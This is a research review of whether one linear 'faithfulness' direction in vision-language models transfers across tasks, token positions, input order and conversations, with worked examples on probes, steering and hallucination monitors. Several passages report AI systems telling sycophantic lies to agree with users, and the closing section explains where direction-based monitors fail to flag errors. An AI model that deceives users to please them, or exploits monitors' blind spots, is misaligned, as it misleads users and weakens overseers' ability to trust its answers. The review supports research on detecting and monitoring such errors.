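### Different routes for different tasks

A fixed direction may also fail because the model sends visual information through different positions for different tasks. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied three tasks in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*: naming an object, locating one object relative to another, and locating an object in the picture. They gave the model one picture, then replaced the activations at the question's text positions in every layer with those from a run on a different picture. If the answer then matched the second picture, the model was reading visual information from the text positions.

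They also blocked attention to the image from the last position and, separately, from the text positions. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task and pictures | Answers that follow the text positions (%) | Accuracy change, last position blocked (points) | Accuracy change, text positions blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, simple shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, natural images | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
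| Relations, simple shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural images | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, simple shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location, natural images | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model named objects by reading the image positions directly, but identified relations through the text positions. The route it used to identify location depended on the pictures. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made object naming rely more on the text positions, but rewording the question did not change the route. The main findings also held in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger Qwen models.

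When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise but kept the text activations from the original run, the model still named the object correctly for 81.9% of natural images. The text positions therefore contain the object's identity, even though the model normally reads it from other positions. A probe trained on relations at the text positions could therefore transfer to object naming, even though steering there might affect only relations.

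The blocking results show how redundancy makes ablations easy to misread. Stopping the last position from attending to the image did not reduce accuracy at naming objects, because the model switched to the other route.

A shared direction is still possible with separate routes, since both end at the last position and the model could evaluate its evidence there. The patching experiments also used only pairs of pictures for which the model answered correctly both times. They therefore show how visual information reaches correct answers, but hallucinations may arise through other routes.

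### The missing test across kinds of error

No study seems to have yet fitted one direction on a VLM's errors about objects, frozen it, and compared it with refitted directions on attributes, relations and counts. The closest results come from steering. Yin and colleagues' vectors, derived from questions about existence, helped fully with counting but only partly with position and colour. Li and colleagues' vector for choosing between image and memory, learned on one group of conflicts, worked far better on colour than on counting.

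Other studies extend model components or detectors, rather than directions, to new tasks. The components that Liu and colleagues found on POPE's object questions also reduced existence errors on AMBER by 10–42% in four of five models, though their effects on relations and attributes were less consistent. The attention heads in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* carried over from counting to colour. *HaloProbe* (2026) extends a detector of invented objects to attributes and relations, but it redefines the detector's inputs and what it predicts, so its success there does not show that a frozen detector transfers.

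Results may differ even within one of these categories. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked models whether objects had attributes that the objects lacked. A model's tendency to say "yes" without an image helped predict its errors about colour but not about material. The evidence the model took from the image predicted individual wrong answers better than this tendency did. A direction that reduces reliance on prior knowledge might therefore correct some colour errors but leave material errors unchanged.

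The missing test would need the same format for every kind of question and as many correct "yes" answers as correct "no" answers. Otherwise a direction could transfer because it detects the answer word, or fail to transfer because the format changed. With four kinds of error, the test would give four scores for directions fitted and tested on the same kind, and twelve for directions tested on a different kind without refitting. Steering with the same four directions would then show whether those that transfer when used to detect errors also transfer when used to control them.

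All of these multimodal experiments use still images. They do not test whether a direction found with still images would also detect an invented sound in a description of a recording, or events in the wrong order in a description of a video.

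## Tests across token positions, input order and long conversations

Activations encode different information at different token positions, so a probe trained at the first word of an answer may be applied to unfamiliar content if it is used for the rest of that answer or for later ones. At the end of the question, the model has to combine the question with the picture and predict how the answer starts. At the fortieth word of a caption, it may only have to predict that "of" follows "in front". After ten turns of conversation, the activations also depend on what the user and the model have said so far.

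### A signal that fades and a direction that moves

A direction can fail at a new token position because the signal has weakened, so grounded and ungrounded answers still differ along it, but by less. It can also fail because the direction has changed, so the answers differ as much as before, but along a different direction. Refitting the direction at the new position distinguishes these two cases.

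Suppose that activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, and that the two groups' averages start 2 apart. The AUROC at the later position is then as follows:

| What has changed | Frozen direction | Refitted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The gap has shrunk to a fifth | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The direction has turned by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| The direction has turned by 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
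| The direction has reversed | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If the signal has weakened, steering more strongly along the old direction might restore it. If the direction has rotated by 90°, steering along the old direction doesn't move activations along the new one, and if it has reversed, the same steering makes answers less grounded.

### Image first or text first

Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so swapping the image and the text changes which can draw on the other. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested how much the order matters in 13 models. They gave each model one passage as text and a conflicting passage as a picture of text. Both passages contradicted the model's prior knowledge, so there were three conflicting answers. They counted a model as following a source only if it gave that source's answer all three times it was tested.

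Their measure is the image-over-text gap, G. If I is the share of questions on which the model follows the image and T the share on which it follows the text, then

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

G runs from −100 (only the text) to 100 (only the image). It does not depend on how often the model follows either source overall, so a model that follows the image in 30% of answers and the text in 10% has the same G of 50 as one that follows them in 3% and 1%. G is easier to read as the image's share of the answers that follow either source, which is (100 + G)/2 percent.

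On one of the two datasets, ConflictQA, G changed sign in 8 of the 13 models when the order was reversed. Seven of those eight favoured whichever source came last.

Lee and colleagues then steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text. For each input order, they took the average activation on examples where the model had followed the text, subtracted the average on examples where it had followed the image, and added the difference to layers 20 to 23 at every generated token. The table gives G.

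| Steering strength | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −38.64 | 77.77 |
| 1 | −45.05 | 80.64 |
| 3 | −70.21 | 64.95 |
| 5 | −86.96 | 60.00 |

With the text first, the image's share fell from 89% to 80%, which made the model slightly more balanced. With the image first, it fell from 31% to 7%, which greatly strengthened the model's existing preference for text. The vectors shifted the model toward text in both orders, as intended, but G started on opposite sides of zero. The difference in G between the two orders grew from 116 to 147 points.

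This is a problem for anyone who wants one setting that makes a model treat its sources evenly. It isn't evidence that the direction changes with the input order, because the researchers used each vector only with the order that produced it. Swapping the two vectors or computing their cosine similarity would test that.

A written instruction to consider both sources together worked better on the same model. It moved G from −69 to −18 with the image first and from 74 to 46 with the text first. But the same instruction made GPT-5.4 less balanced in both orders.

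The steering figures are rough because the researchers had only 135 pairs of passages for this model and held out some of them for the test. The unsteered gap with the image first was −39 on the held-out examples but −69 on the full set. The images were also pictures of text, which Qwen2.5-VL could transcribe almost perfectly, so order might affect steering differently with photographs.

### Visual information in the later part of a caption

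In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that visual information fades as a model writes a caption, using 500 MSCOCO photographs. GPT-4o identified the words for things the caption mentioned correctly, things it invented, and visible things it left out. At each step of the caption, the researchers used the logit lens to see where these words ranked in the model's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Between the first and last third of the caption, words for real things fell in the ranking and words for invented things rose. The researchers attribute this to the model's own text gradually diluting the visual information.

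The order in which captions mention things could produce much of the same pattern. A caption that has just mentioned a dog is less likely to mention it again, so "dog" falls in the ranking. Invented objects tend to appear late in captions, so their words rise late. The visible things that the caption left out are a fairer test, and the paper describes their ranking as relatively high throughout, at around 5,000th. A probe could also still read a fact from the activations after it has dropped out of the word scores.

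Their method, VISTA, takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, subtracts the activation at the same token when the image is removed, and adds a multiple of the difference at every later token. Combined with a step that mixes in word scores from slightly earlier layers, it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an invented object from 46.4% to 20.4%.

A vector taken from one position was therefore useful at many later ones, which fits fading better than a change of direction. But VISTA computes a new vector for each image, and the vector encodes what that image contains. Adding it may simply reinforce the information that the image contains, for example, a dog. A fixed direction averaged over many images would lose most of that information. The right strength also depended on the length of the answer, since the researchers cut it from 0.17 to 0.01 for POPE's yes-or-no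 questions.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that VISTA lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate only from 46.0% to 44.6%.

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, reuse the activation at the end of the prompt without subtracting anything. In InstructBLIP, this activation was on average more similar to the vectors for real objects' names than to those for invented ones. The researchers therefore treat it as a grounding signal, c, and blend it into layer 10 at each new token:

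h becomes (1 − α)h + αc

With a constant α, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 55.2% to 35.2% in LLaVA-1.5, from 55.6% to 32.4% in InstructBLIP and from 33.0% to 26.0% in LLaVA-NeXT. On AMBER, the share of real objects that descriptions covered changed by less than 3 percentage points in each model. Adjusting α for every token worked about equally well on captions.

It is surprising that this works, because c comes from the final layer and the method inserts it at layer 10, where the same numbers could represent something else. As with Su and colleagues' vector, part of the improvement may come from position rather than the picture, because c is taken when the model is about to begin its caption. VISTA's subtraction should remove much of the effect of position, since both of its runs end at the same word. A good control would be to blend in c from a different photograph.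 If hallucinations fell just as much, the improvement would not depend on the picture's contents.

### The same direction at varying strength

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed vectors do poorly on captions because the image matters for only a few of the words. They compared the log probability of each token in the model's own responses with and without the image, keeping the preceding text the same. The difference was close to zero for most tokens. If the image shifts the activation by v at one token in ten and has no consistent effect elsewhere, averaging over all the tokens gives v/10 plus noise from the other tokens.

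They therefore built a direction for each layer by comparing the tokens that depended most on the image with those that depended least. They refined these directions using answers that people had corrected. While the model runs, their method applies the directions more strongly at tokens where the predictions with and without the image differ more. The table gives results on AMBER, in percent.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5, responses with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5, real objects covered | Qwen2.5-VL, responses with a hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL, real objects covered |
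|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.4 | 50.3 | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Initial directions, constant strength | 35.9 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Refined directions, constant strength | 28.1 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Refined directions, varying strength | 19.7 | 51.8 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

The last two rows use the same directions, so the further improvement comes from varying the strength. Each layer's vector stays the same for every picture and word and still works throughout a caption, which is encouraging for a fixed direction. But varying the strength requires a second run without the image at each step, which doubles the time and supplies information that the direction lacks.

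The initial directions may not represent grounding well. Like the probes in *HalluWord*, they may partly distinguish kinds of words. That could explain why they barely reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations and made it mention fewer real objects.

### Conversations about pictures and videos

Models often become less accurate over a conversation even though the image is still available. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, built 4,992 six-turn dialogues about real photographs, with a misleading claim at the third turn. Accuracy fell sharply in turns 3 to 5, then recovered considerably at turn 6, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The paper concludes that the text history suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. This is reasonable, but the recovery doesn't show whether the evidence had faded at the answer position or moved to another direction.

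The model's own earlier replies seem to cause some of the errors in long conversations. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports that when models did not see the conversation history, the rate of invented objects stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns. It attributes the greater risk of hallucination to long contexts. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, separated the effect of length from that of the replies. They asked 18 models to identify something in a video from several true clues, such as "It collides with something blue." All 24 video frames stayed in the context. Compared with their accuracy when the clues came in a single paragraph, the models kept 97.0% when the clues came in a single list and 75.2% when they came one per turn.

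Deleting the models' earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in the six models tested. Deletion also shifts later tokens to earlier positions, so the researchers also hid the replies while keeping the remaining tokens' position numbers the same. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points in five models, so the change in position numbers can't fully explain the gain.

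They then greyed out the frames that contained the evidence and compared the effect with that of greying out other frames. Which frames they greyed out mattered much less in the turn-by-turn conversations than in single prompts, and deleting the replies made it matter more in all seven models tested. A floor effect could explain part of this, since accuracy has less room to fall when a model is already wrong.

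Suresh and colleagues also tried steering, using a separate vector for each question that points towards the model's state when it receives all the clues at once. This added 8.2 points over hiding the replies alone in LLaVA-Video-7B and 1.9 in Qwen3-VL-8B, but brought no clear gain in two InternVL3.5 models. Because the vector changes with the question, the experiment does not test whether a fixed direction stays valid throughout a conversation.

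### Answers that change sides

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a fixed direction over a conversation. It mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which can take images, but the experiments used only text and the direction concerned factual truth.

The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer word. Their score, the margin, is the probe's output for the correct answer minus its output for the wrong one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means the probe's output is higher for wrong answers on average.

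The first probe reversed after the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers, with the margin on basic science questions turning negative. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that still worked under that prompt.

They tested this sturdier direction on two ready-made conversations, which they replayed as if Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

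| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation (%) | After consciousness (%) | After chakras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

At the same point in the conversation, the direction still ranked answers about general facts correctly, so it had not faded or reversed as a whole. Only answers about one topic had changed sides. The direction may therefore represent what fits the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. It changed much less after the model had told a science-fiction story, where the pretence was explicit. The flip was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

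The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers tested this with a different direction, read just before the answer, that normally pushes the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push had about the same effect as with no conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore not work in another, and the study covered only a few.

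If a grounding direction behaved the same way, a user who kept insisting that a blue banana was yellow might make "yellow" register as the grounded answer. Questions about the rest of the picture could still get normal readings, so a developer who checked the direction only on those would miss the problem.

### Directions that turn from layer to layer

A direction can also change between layers at a single position. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied text-only questions in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the average difference between activations on true and false statements, once with the model instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. In the early layers where this difference was clear, the two directions were nearly parallel. They began to separate at around layer 9, became orthogonal, and were almost opposite by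 the later layers.

The researchers describe this as the model retrieving the fact and then transforming it. Some of the reversal may come from the design, because they kept only trials in which the model obeyed, so every true statement in the lying condition led to the answer "False". If late layers represent the word the model is about to say, the two directions have to be opposite there, even if nothing has rotated. Copying activations from a few attention heads in the lying run into the honest run changed both the answers and the angle, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie.

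The paper used hallucination as a comparison, since nobody instructs a model to hallucinate. On questions that the model usually got wrong, true and false statements were harder to separate, and the activations formed curves instead of a straight line. The paper suggests that the model has no stable representation to rotate in these cases. If that also holds for images, a direction fitted to confident answers may have no counterpart when the model is guessing.

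### Tests still needed with several turns or images

Tests of a fixed grounding direction on image dialogues, sets of images or video frames are hard to find. Li and colleagues list dialogue as a limitation of VISTA, and Fazli and colleagues leave multiple images and video to future work.

A test over dialogue could use the same pictures and questions at turns 1, 3 and 6, with and without a false claim in between. Researchers would fit a direction at turn 1, freeze it, and compare it with directions refitted at the later turns. They would need to label answers by what the picture shows, not what the model says, and score questions about the false claim separately. Otherwise, a reversal on that one topic could look like a general weakening over the conversation.

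When a prompt includes several images, the model can also base its answer on the wrong one. If the user asks about the second photograph and the model describes the first, a direction that only measures how much the model relies on images would not detect the error.

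## What a failure to transfer would imply

Suppose a researcher fits a direction on questions about absent objects, and it separates grounded from invented answers almost perfectly. On questions about colour, the same direction does little better than chance. The model may have no general direction for faithfulness, but several other explanations fit this result equally well.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
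|---|---|
| The probe learned cues specific to its task | A probe trained on many varied tasks does better on a new one |
| The scale or threshold shifted | Accuracy falls but AUROC does not |
| The signal spans a few dimensions | The new task's direction lies in the small subspace that the old tasks' directions span |
| The direction rotates with context | The old direction works again after a mapping learned without faithfulness labels |
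| Different errors have different mechanisms | Training on more kinds of error does not help with a new kind |
| The model computes no general variable for faithfulness | Probes work only while either the picture or the answer stays the same |

A shifted threshold is the easiest to rule out. The others take more work, and several could be true at once.

### A shared direction that fails to transfer

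A direction can exist, work on every task and still be missed by the usual test. Let y be +1 for a grounded answer and −1 for an ungrounded one, and let the activations on task k be

h = y(g + 2s_k) + noise

Here g is a faithfulness direction that all tasks share, and s_k is the direction of a cue that occurs only in task k, such as the typical wording of its correct answers. These directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 along every axis.

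The difference of means on task 1 points along g + 2s₁, which has length √5. The two groups average +2.24 and −2.24 along this direction, so the probe is right 98.7% of the time. On task 2 the cue s₁ is absent, so the averages shrink to ±0.45 and accuracy drops to 67.3%. The directions fitted on the two tasks have a cosine of only 0.2. But g alone would be right 84.1% of the time on both tasks, even though these results look like evidence for separate directions.

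The mean difference misses g because the task's own cue is twice as strong. Pooling several tasks weakens the cues, since each one appears in only a fraction of the data. With K tasks pooled, accuracy on a new task is

Φ(1 / √(1 + 4/K))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Tasks pooled | Accuracy on a new task, g present (%) | Accuracy on a new task, g absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 50 |
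| 2 | 71.8 | 50 |
| 10 | 80.1 | 50 |
| No limit | 84.1 | 50 |

Failure to transfer counts against a shared direction if the direction was fitted on data pooled from a wide range of tasks. Poor transfer from one task to another does not refute a shared direction, and neither does a low cosine similarity between the directions found on different tasks.

Pooling tasks weakens a cue only if some of the tasks lack it. If all ten share a cue, for example because they all use yes-or-no questions about the same photographs, accuracy on a new task without that cue stays at 67.3%, however many more tasks with the cue the researcher adds.

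The test task also has to be outside the training pool. Without g, a probe trained on ten tasks still gets 73.6% on each of those ten, because it adds up their separate cues. It gets 99.4% if the noise is a quarter as large. On an eleventh task, it is at chance at both noise levels.

### The same pattern in trained models

Truthfulness in text-only models shows a similar pattern. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes were close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

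The paper concludes that a general truth direction exists despite the poor transfer. The transfer among the five kinds of statement supports a direction shared by those five. The joint probe is weaker evidence, because the researchers tested it on new examples from domains it had trained on, where a sum of separate directions could also succeed. They acknowledge this possibility when discussing why their general direction did not steer well. In an 8-billion-parameter model, domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers on average, while the general direction slightly weakened it.

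Ying and colleagues also offer a measure of similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between their domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the worked example, the similarity between the two tasks' probes is 0.45 by this measure and 0.2 by the ordinary cosine.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks because the weighted cosine is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. One probe was fitted on the test domain and is almost always right there, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as being right. The weighted cosine is therefore just another measure of how well a probe transfers, and computing it requires labels from the new task. The result does show that the low ordinary cosines between truth directions, which Azizian and colleagues took as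 evidence of separate directions, are weak evidence on their own.

Two tasks can also share a component in a VLM even when a probe transfers weakly between them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to tell left from right in Qwen2-VL-2B. On objects arranged vertically, it was only 60% accurate. Yet amplifying the activations along its direction corrected a third of the model's errors about above and below, far more than random directions did. The paper suggests that the two axes share a component for the order of the objects, which the probe's accuracy alone would probably not have revealed.

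### Small subspaces and rotations

A linear feature may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when it does by whether the feature is reducible, meaning that some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently. The days of the week are not reducible, because models arrange them in a circle. Two of the models studied use that circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

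By this definition, separate directions for colour and counting would count as two features, rather than one two-dimensional feature, if each question concerns only colour or only number, because the two directions would never be active together. A question that involves both, such as "Are there three blue bananas?", would be more informative. If a model can be faithful about the colour and unfaithful about the number, and the readings along the two directions vary independently, it has two features.

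The subspace explanation predicts that once there are enough tasks to determine the subspace, the direction for a new task will lie in it. Suppose that three tasks have directions at 0°, 60° and 120° in one plane, with the groups' averages at +2 and −2 along each and the same noise as before. Each direction is 97.7% accurate on its own task. The first direction is 84.1% accurate on the second task and 15.9% accurate on the third, so it appears not to transfer to the third at all. But the third direction is the second minus the first, so it lies in the plane that the first two determine. A new direction is unlikely to lie in that plane by chance, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average only about 0.05% of its squared length in any given plane.

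If the direction rotates with context instead, a researcher can try to undo the rotation, perhaps by adapting a method from Shi and colleagues. They used a linear map, learned without hallucination labels, to carry a hallucination detector from one VLM to another. Their detector was a recurrent network, not a single direction. When they repeated the test on a second dataset, HalLoc-Instruct, with all 30 ordered pairs of six models, F1 averaged 84.9% and varied little with the model that supplied the detector.

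Within one model, the equivalent test would be to ask the same question about the same picture at turn 1 and turn 6 of a conversation. The researcher would learn a linear map from the turn-6 activations to the turn-1 activations, then apply the turn-1 direction. If the direction worked again, the signal would have moved rather than disappeared. Such a rotation would not explain the conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues saw answers about one topic switch sides along the direction while general facts did not.

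In the HalLoc-Instruct result, the detector may have relied partly on the text, because all six models processed the same supplied answers. Researchers could check this by giving those answers to a text-only model.

### Errors that a reliance direction would miss

Some errors may have nothing to do with how much the model relies on the image. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* traces one group of errors to overlap between the vectors for different objects. The researchers showed three VLMs pictures with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. They measured how similar the requested shape's vector was to its closest match among the vectors for the other shapes in the picture.

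Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the requested shape was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar shapes made the models miss objects in the image and report absent ones.

Such a hallucination could arise from adding the vectors for two objects. If the vector for a purple heart is an equal mix of "purple" and "heart", a purple star and a blue heart each have a cosine of 0.5 with it, so together they register as strongly as one real purple heart. The model would be taking both the color and the shape from the image, so a direction that measures reliance on the image would not be expected to flag the error.

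The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The researchers grouped the trials by similarity and correlated the groups' averages, which hides most of the variation between individual trials. Pictures with more shapes are also more likely to contain a close match and are probably harder for other reasons. Comparing pictures with the same number of shapes would help to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the number of shapes.

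Other evidence for several mechanisms includes the difference between colour and material errors in *When Visual Signals Mislead*. The variance argument from Liu, Zhong and colleagues is weaker, because differences between pictures could explain their figures.

The best test is to fit a direction on every kind of error but one, then test it on the excluded kind. If it fails there but a direction fitted on the excluded kind works, separate mechanisms become the more likely explanation. If both fail, the model may have misread the picture at an earlier stage, leaving nothing for any direction to detect.

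### A relation the model may never compute

A model can represent an image's content and its own answer without representing whether the two match. Let p be +1 if a banana in a picture is blue and −1 if it is yellow, and let s be +1 if the model's answer is "blue" and −1 if it is "yellow". The answer is faithful when p and s are equal.

| Picture (p) | Answer (s) | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes |
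| −1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | no |

The faithful and unfaithful cases both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line separates the two groups either. To represent the match as a direction, the model has to compute it as an additional feature.

A dataset can easily hide this problem. If every picture in it shows a blue banana, p is always +1 and a probe can score 100% by detecting only whether the answer is "blue". On pictures of yellow bananas, the same probe gets every answer wrong. A researcher might describe this as a faithfulness direction that reverses on ordinary images, although the probe was detecting the color named in the answer rather than faithfulness.

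Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a network can encode whether two attributes match as a linear direction. They trained a one-layer model on made-up facts, each pairing a subject with an attribute. The model learned to compare the attribute it predicted with the one in its input. When the two matched, parts of its activation cancelled out, making the activation shorter. The model then rescaled every activation to the same length, as language models do between layers, so the parts that had not cancelled became larger. The researchers proved that without this rescaling, no linear direction in the model's output at the attribute separates true from false.

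Suppose one entry of an activation is always 1, and the other entries are all 0 for a match but have a combined length of √3 for a mismatch. The activation's total length is then 1 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. Rescaling it to length 1 leaves the constant entry at 1 for a match but reduces it to 0.5 for a mismatch, so a probe can now separate the two using that entry alone.

A VLM could compare a word with its visual evidence, but only after the word appears. At the end of the question there is no answer yet, so a probe there can at best predict whether the answer will be faithful. A direction found there might not transfer to the answer word, because it may represent that prediction rather than the result of a comparison.

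It is also unclear whether VLMs have much reason to learn the comparison. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that text-only models do, because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps predict the next. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. When trained only on true statements, their toy model still learned to separate true from false, but a more flexible version, which also learned where to attend, did not. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that VLMs' usual training data lacks mismatched images. VLMs may therefore be closer to the flexible version.

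A fair test needs all four combinations in the table above, for many objects and colours, with some combinations held out of training. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used this kind of split to test whether probes could decode the positions of points in a chart. The training images covered every horizontal and vertical coordinate, but the test images combined them in new ways. For faithfulness, the probe has to be linear, because a nonlinear probe could compute the match from p and s even if the model never computed it.

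### When steering fails to transfer

Steering can fail on a new task even if the tasks share a direction, for example because the vector may be unreliable on its original task too. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a text-only model. Steering moved 29–43% of test examples in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vectors. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours.

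Two measurements predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer: how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agreed in direction with their average, and how well that average separated the two groups. If faithful and unfaithful answers about colour score poorly on both, even a vector fitted on colour will probably steer poorly, so the failure of a vector fitted on objects would be weak evidence about transfer.

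Braun also found that vectors built for the same behaviour with different types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 but worked about equally well on average. So directions that look unrelated can have similar effects.

A direction can also fail to transfer because of the method used to find it. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* compared vectors from probes with vectors from average activations for steering colours in real photographs. In Qwen, the probe vectors produced the intended colour 3.7% of the time, and the vectors from averages did so 84.7% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the probes learned shortcuts. The choice of pictures may also have contributed, since the probes were trained on scenes with several shapes and the averages came from pictures with one. A researcher whose probe direction fails to steer should try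 a mean difference before attributing the failure to the model.

Even a good direction can help on one task and harm another, depending on how the rest of the system uses it. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) studied the direction that separates images from text in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of image and text encoders. Removing it lowered image classification accuracy by about 2 percentage points and made it harder to find the right caption for an image. But when a single search index contained both images and text, removing the direction raised a ranking score from 0.0002 to 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction had caused items of the same type as the query to rank above the relevant ones.

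Those encoders don't generate text, but the same reasoning applies to a VLM's final layer. If u_blue and u_yellow are the vectors that the model uses to score the two words, then adding αd changes the gap between their scores by

α d·(u_blue − u_yellow)

apart from the effect of rescaling. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant vectors are those for "yes" and "no", and the change can have a different size or sign. The strength of steering may therefore need resetting on each task. When Sharma and Saxena predicted the effects of their interventions on an encoder they had not used before, they got the sign right in 10 of 12 cases, but only one of seven predicted ranges contained the measured value.

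### What successful transfer would leave open

A direction can also transfer perfectly without representing faithfulness. Suppose that every ungrounded answer in every task is "yes" and every grounded one is "no". If the only signal is a direction of strength 2 for the answer word, a probe is 97.7% accurate on every task, including new ones. A direction for the yes-or-no bias that accounts for many of the gains from steering would pass this test unless the test set had equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded answers for each answer word. Pairing answers to nearly the same question, as *Mirage Probes* does, controls for many other cues.

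Successful steering on a new task is not conclusive either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along one direction can have the intended effect through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

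The activation for an input of 1 is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its value along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the value from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The signal normally passes through the third entry, which has not changed, so the intervention only seems to have found where the network stores its input.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a text-only model, on a task of choosing between two names. Patching one learned direction in an MLP layer reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' scores by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

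Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, which gives some reassurance about the learned vector in *Seeing or Knowing?* Their interpretation has drawn a response, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between used and unused directions in the small network depends on the choice of axes.

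The same effect could make steering fail on a new task even if the model handles that task the same way as the original. The intervention relies on the unused entry differing between the two runs, and on another task the entry might not differ.

### Monitors built on one direction

A developer who uses a direction to flag ungrounded answers needs to know how well it works on the deployed task, regardless of why it might fail there. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are ungrounded and the monitor uses the task 1 direction from the worked example. On task 1, about 890 answers pass without a warning, and only about one of them is ungrounded. On task 2, about 638 pass, 33 of them ungrounded, and the monitor flags 295 grounded answers. If the direction does not separate grounded from ungrounded answers on a new task, 10% of the unflagged answers are ungrounded, the same as without a monitor.

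The lack of a warning is therefore poor evidence that an answer is grounded. It shows only that the activation did not resemble those from the ungrounded answers used to fit the direction. The image encoder may have encoded the image incorrectly, or the answer may contain a kind of error that the direction does not detect.

The developer should test the monitor on real questions from the deployed task, with labels based on what the pictures show, and report the results separately for each kind of question. Small tests can mislead, because a monitor that catches all 30 ungrounded answers in a test could still miss about 10% of such answers in use.

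The test also needs repeating when the model changes. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They recommend training detectors on the most varied data possible, and warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.
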